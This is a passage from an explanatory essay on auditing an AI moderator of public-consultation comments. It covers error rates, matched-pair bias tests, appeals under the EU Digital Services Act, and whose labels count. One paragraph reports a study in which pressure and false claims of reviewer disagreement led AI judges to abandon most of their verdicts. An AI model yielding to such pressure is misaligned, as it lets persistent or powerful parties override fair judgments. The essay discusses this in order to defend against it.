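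A reliable interval can still be too wide to be useful. For the trend across reply levels in the news comments, the typical margin of error was 1.34 points with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels were therefore enough to rule out Haiku's rise, but even 8,000 couldn't distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend. A council should expect an audit to show only that any bias in its mediator is probably smaller than a certain amount, not that there is none.

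### From toxicity trends to moderation errors

Yue and Vance used the method to measure toxicity, so auditing a mediator's decisions would require some changes. The main quantity would be the false positive rate for each group of comments, such as those that accuse the authority and those that defend it. If *Y* is 1 when the mediator flags a comment and *Z* is 1 when people say that it breaks the site's rule, the rate for group *g* is

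$$\text{FPR}_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} Y_i\,(1 - Z_i)}{\sum_{i \in g} (1 - Z_i)}$$

Threadsafe can estimate both sums, and its placebo statistics already combine totals like these. Dividing one estimate by another introduces a slight bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

The practical changes are larger. Raters need the site's rule and the thread as well as a definition of toxicity. Somebody has to record whom each comment accuses. The site must keep the text of comments it withheld and the originals of comments it reworded, or nobody can audit those decisions. The published coverage figures may not hold for this use, so an auditor should first run similar simulations on a set of fully labelled moderation decisions. If the consultation has only 800 comments, it is simpler to read them all.

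Missed abuse is harder to measure because it is rare and sits among the comments that the mediator let through. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), annotators reviewed 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled six of these and none of the safe posts, so an auditor who checked only labelled posts would have found no errors and missed the other 21 unsafe posts.

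Even with that sample, catching six out of 27 means the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. People would have to read roughly 3,700 posts to find 100 unsafe ones at this frequency. A model's scores can direct them to likelier cases, but a polite proposal to exclude refugees may score low, so low-scoring comments need a fair chance of selection too. Yue and Vance also point out that sending annotators to likely abuse concentrates their exposure to it.

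### A test with matched pairs

An auditor can write matched pairs of comments to detect bias, rather than wait for suitable comments to arrive. Suppose the auditor writes 200 pairs of accusations that differ only in the political side of the accused. One comment reads, "The Labour councillor in charge of water saw the lab results in March and kept the supply on. Coward." The other has "Conservative" in place of "Labour".

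The mediator gives both comments the same verdict in 160 pairs. In 30 pairs it flags only the accusation against Labour, and in 10 it flags only the accusation against the Conservatives. McNemar's test ignores the 160 pairs and checks whether the other 40 are split more unevenly than chance would explain:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30 - 10)^2}{30 + 10} = 10$$

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.002. If the mediator were equally likely to flip in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand such tests. The mediator flagged 20 more of the 200 accusations when they were against Labour, a difference of 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16 points. This is good evidence that the party name affects its verdicts on these comments.

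The test doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, so people still have to label the pairs. If all the comments are acceptable, the mediator wrongly silences more of Labour's critics. If they all contain threats, it is worse at protecting Conservatives. The test also doesn't measure how often residents write such comments, so the gap in the real consultation could be larger or smaller.

The *p*-value also assumes that the pairs are independent. An auditor who writes 20 sentences and inserts ten different names into each has 200 pairs, but an odd reaction by the mediator to one sentence could cause ten flips.

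Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness. A mediator that flagged all 400 comments would pass with no flips. Erratic verdicts could also hide a bias. If 100 pairs flipped one way and 80 the other, the gap would still be 10 points, but chi-square would be only 2.2 and *p* about 0.14. The auditor should therefore submit each comment more than once to see how often the verdict on the same comment changes.

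### What to report

An audit report should give counts as well as percentages, because one mistake in a group of 20 acceptable comments changes the error rate by five percentage points.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False positives by speaker group and by target | People label a sample of all comments | Small groups |
| Missed abuse by speaker group and by target | People label comments that the mediator allowed | Checking only comments that users reported |
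| Flips on matched pairs | The mediator judges both versions | Many pairs from one template |
| Stability under rewording | The mediator judges several versions with the same meaning | A mediator can be consistently wrong |
| Accusations that survive rewriting | Authors compare the two versions | Authors who don't reply |

An audit needs separate figures for speakers and for the targets of their criticism. A mediator could treat speakers from every district alike and still protect senior officials better than it protects junior technicians. To learn about speakers, a site can invite participants to describe themselves, but it should not share their answers with the mediator.

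Sorting false positives by kind also helps. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) looked at the 0.5% of tweets that a hate-speech model scored highest. On average across languages, 38% of these tweets were profane or aggressive but didn't target a protected group. They were the largest category of false positives, and the resident's insults would belong in it. Other false positives quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it, as someone reporting abuse might.

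*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested the stability of nine frontier models' verdicts on tasks including toxicity and safety judgments. Changes that added no information, such as a random string in the instructions, altered 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. When repeatedly challenged with scripted objections, the models changed 25–71% of their verdicts. When another model challenged them over ten turns and adapted its arguments, they changed 62–91%.

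Those rates would probably be lower on ordinary comments, because the researchers chose items that models were likely to be uncertain about. They also avoided paraphrases, which can subtly change a text's meaning. An auditor who rewords comments should have people confirm that the accusation hasn't changed.

Most changes under pressure moved the verdict away from the correct answer. This may be partly because a judge that starts out mostly right has more correct verdicts to change than incorrect ones. Still, a mediator shouldn't let participants argue with it about a verdict. An official with time and a press office could pressure it into changing a verdict more easily than a parent could. One of the most effective opening moves in the study was simply to claim that three independent reviewers disagreed.

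When the mediator rewrites a comment, the person who wrote it should judge whether the accusation survived. The site can show them both versions and ask about each part of the accusation separately, such as what the officials knew. Asking only whether they are satisfied wouldn't be enough, since Röttger and colleagues found that people accept AI versions that change how they come across. If 60 of 100 commenters reply and 54 say that the accusation survived, that is 90% of replies, but the share for all 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

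### Appeals and outside review

An audit finds patterns, but it may come too late for a resident whose comment is missing now. That resident needs to be able to appeal to a person who took no part in the first decision, unlike the appeal at Meta that went back to one of the original reviewers. The new reviewer should see the thread and the resident's explanation, but not the model's score or verdict until they have reached their own.

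The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of this compulsory for online platforms. A platform that restricts a post must tell the author why and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 (reproduced online by the law firm Hannes Snellman) also requires platforms to answer complaints with a reasoned decision. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, which may not be made "solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording may let staff supervise the process without examining each complaint. A local consultation will have few enough appeals for someone to read them all.

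Users can also go to an independent dispute body. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine certified bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Users can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or to leave up a post they reported. The rulings don't bind platforms, which only have to engage with them in good faith.

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, one of the Act's dispute bodies, overturned 59% of the nearly 3,000 decisions for which it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

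| Type of decision | Reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed for harassment or bullying | 40 | 43% |
| Removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Left up after a hate-speech report | 1,433 | 70% |

These figures don't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Somebody who doesn't know that a comment has disappeared also can't appeal. A council should therefore report how many people appealed as well as how many won, and review a random sample of decisions that nobody contested.

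Winning an appeal may not achieve much either. In more than 7,000 other cases, Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content, so nobody assessed what the user had posted. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work, found that the final outcome matched its recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and a water consultation might have closed by then. A site should either answer appeals before the closing date or extend the deadline for people whose comments it wrongly withheld.

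The Act won't cover every mediator. Its definition of an online platform, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, leaves out minor and purely ancillary features of another service, which may exempt some comment sections. Most of the platform rules also exempt micro and small enterprises, according to the European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026). A site outside the law can still copy its useful parts: written reasons, a fresh reviewer and an outside body that doesn't answer to the people accused.

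Human review may also make decisions easier to accept. Wiesner (2026), in *Tackling (misleading) incivility online*, surveyed 572 Austrian internet users and found that they accepted human moderation more readily than AI moderation. But people may accept a wrong human decision, so an audit still needs the error rates.

### Whose judgment to audit against

All these error rates depend on who supplies the human reference labels. In Barnoy's study of AOL, users evaluated ten comments that raised moderation concerns, two in each of five categories. Users would have published 66% and the AI system was inclined to publish 70%, but professional moderators had published only half. OpenWeb, the company that runs AOL's comment sections, collected the data.

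Users agreed with the AI system on 65% of decisions and with the professionals on 54%. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.19 and 0.09, because judges who publish most comments will often agree by chance. An auditor who took the professionals' decisions as the reference would find the AI system too lenient, while one who took the users' decisions would find the professionals too strict. Barnoy treats neither group as a gold standard. Professionals apply institutional rules and manage legal risk, while users' decisions better reflect what a community tolerates.

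Community tolerance is sometimes a poor guide. Users chose to keep doxxing comments up 84% of the time. That figure is based on only two comments, shown without their threads, so it may not apply to doxxing in general. But a technician whose address is posted online needs protection even if most residents would leave it up.

Auditors should ask raters separately whether a comment is rude and whether the site should remove it. When the users kept a comment up, they said 38% of the time that it wasn't toxic and 35% of the time that it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. A reference label that records only toxicity would count the second answer as support for a flag.

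Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, studied disagreements between demographic groups using judgments by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women, racial minorities and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents were more likely than their counterparts to want the same comments removed, although the gaps for women and LGB respondents were only two or three percentage points.

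Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams of 20 people. Whether a rated comment stayed depended on the recorded judgment of one team member, chosen at random from those who had rated it. Moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5% when men made up 10% of the team, but by only 12% when men made up 90%. Matching the team to the US population didn't equalise protection. LGB users got as much protection as others only when LGB people made up about 40% of the team, or roughly 70% if a majority of five moderators decided.

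This is a strong argument against assuming that a representative panel is automatically fair to minorities. But the measure covers only the protection people get from comments they find toxic. A team that deleted everything would score perfectly, even though it would silence every resident. An auditor who uses this measure also needs to count the legitimate accusations each team would remove.

Different questions also call for different judges. The author knows best whether a rewrite still makes the accusation they intended. People who speak a dialect can better judge whether a phrase in it is hostile. The technician can explain why a remark about her car frightened her, and she may know about earlier incidents that the panel doesn't. But the panel should make the final decision on whether the resident's comment was abuse or a threat. It should apply the published rule and be independent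 of both the officials and the resident.

The panel may still split along community lines. Suppose the mediator flags 100 comments. Raters from the general population call 20 acceptable, while raters from the affected district call 45 acceptable. The auditors should publish both figures and the comments that divided the groups, with private details removed. As with training labels, the site's operators should state which group's judgment they follow. They should choose that group before they see which choice makes the mediator look better.
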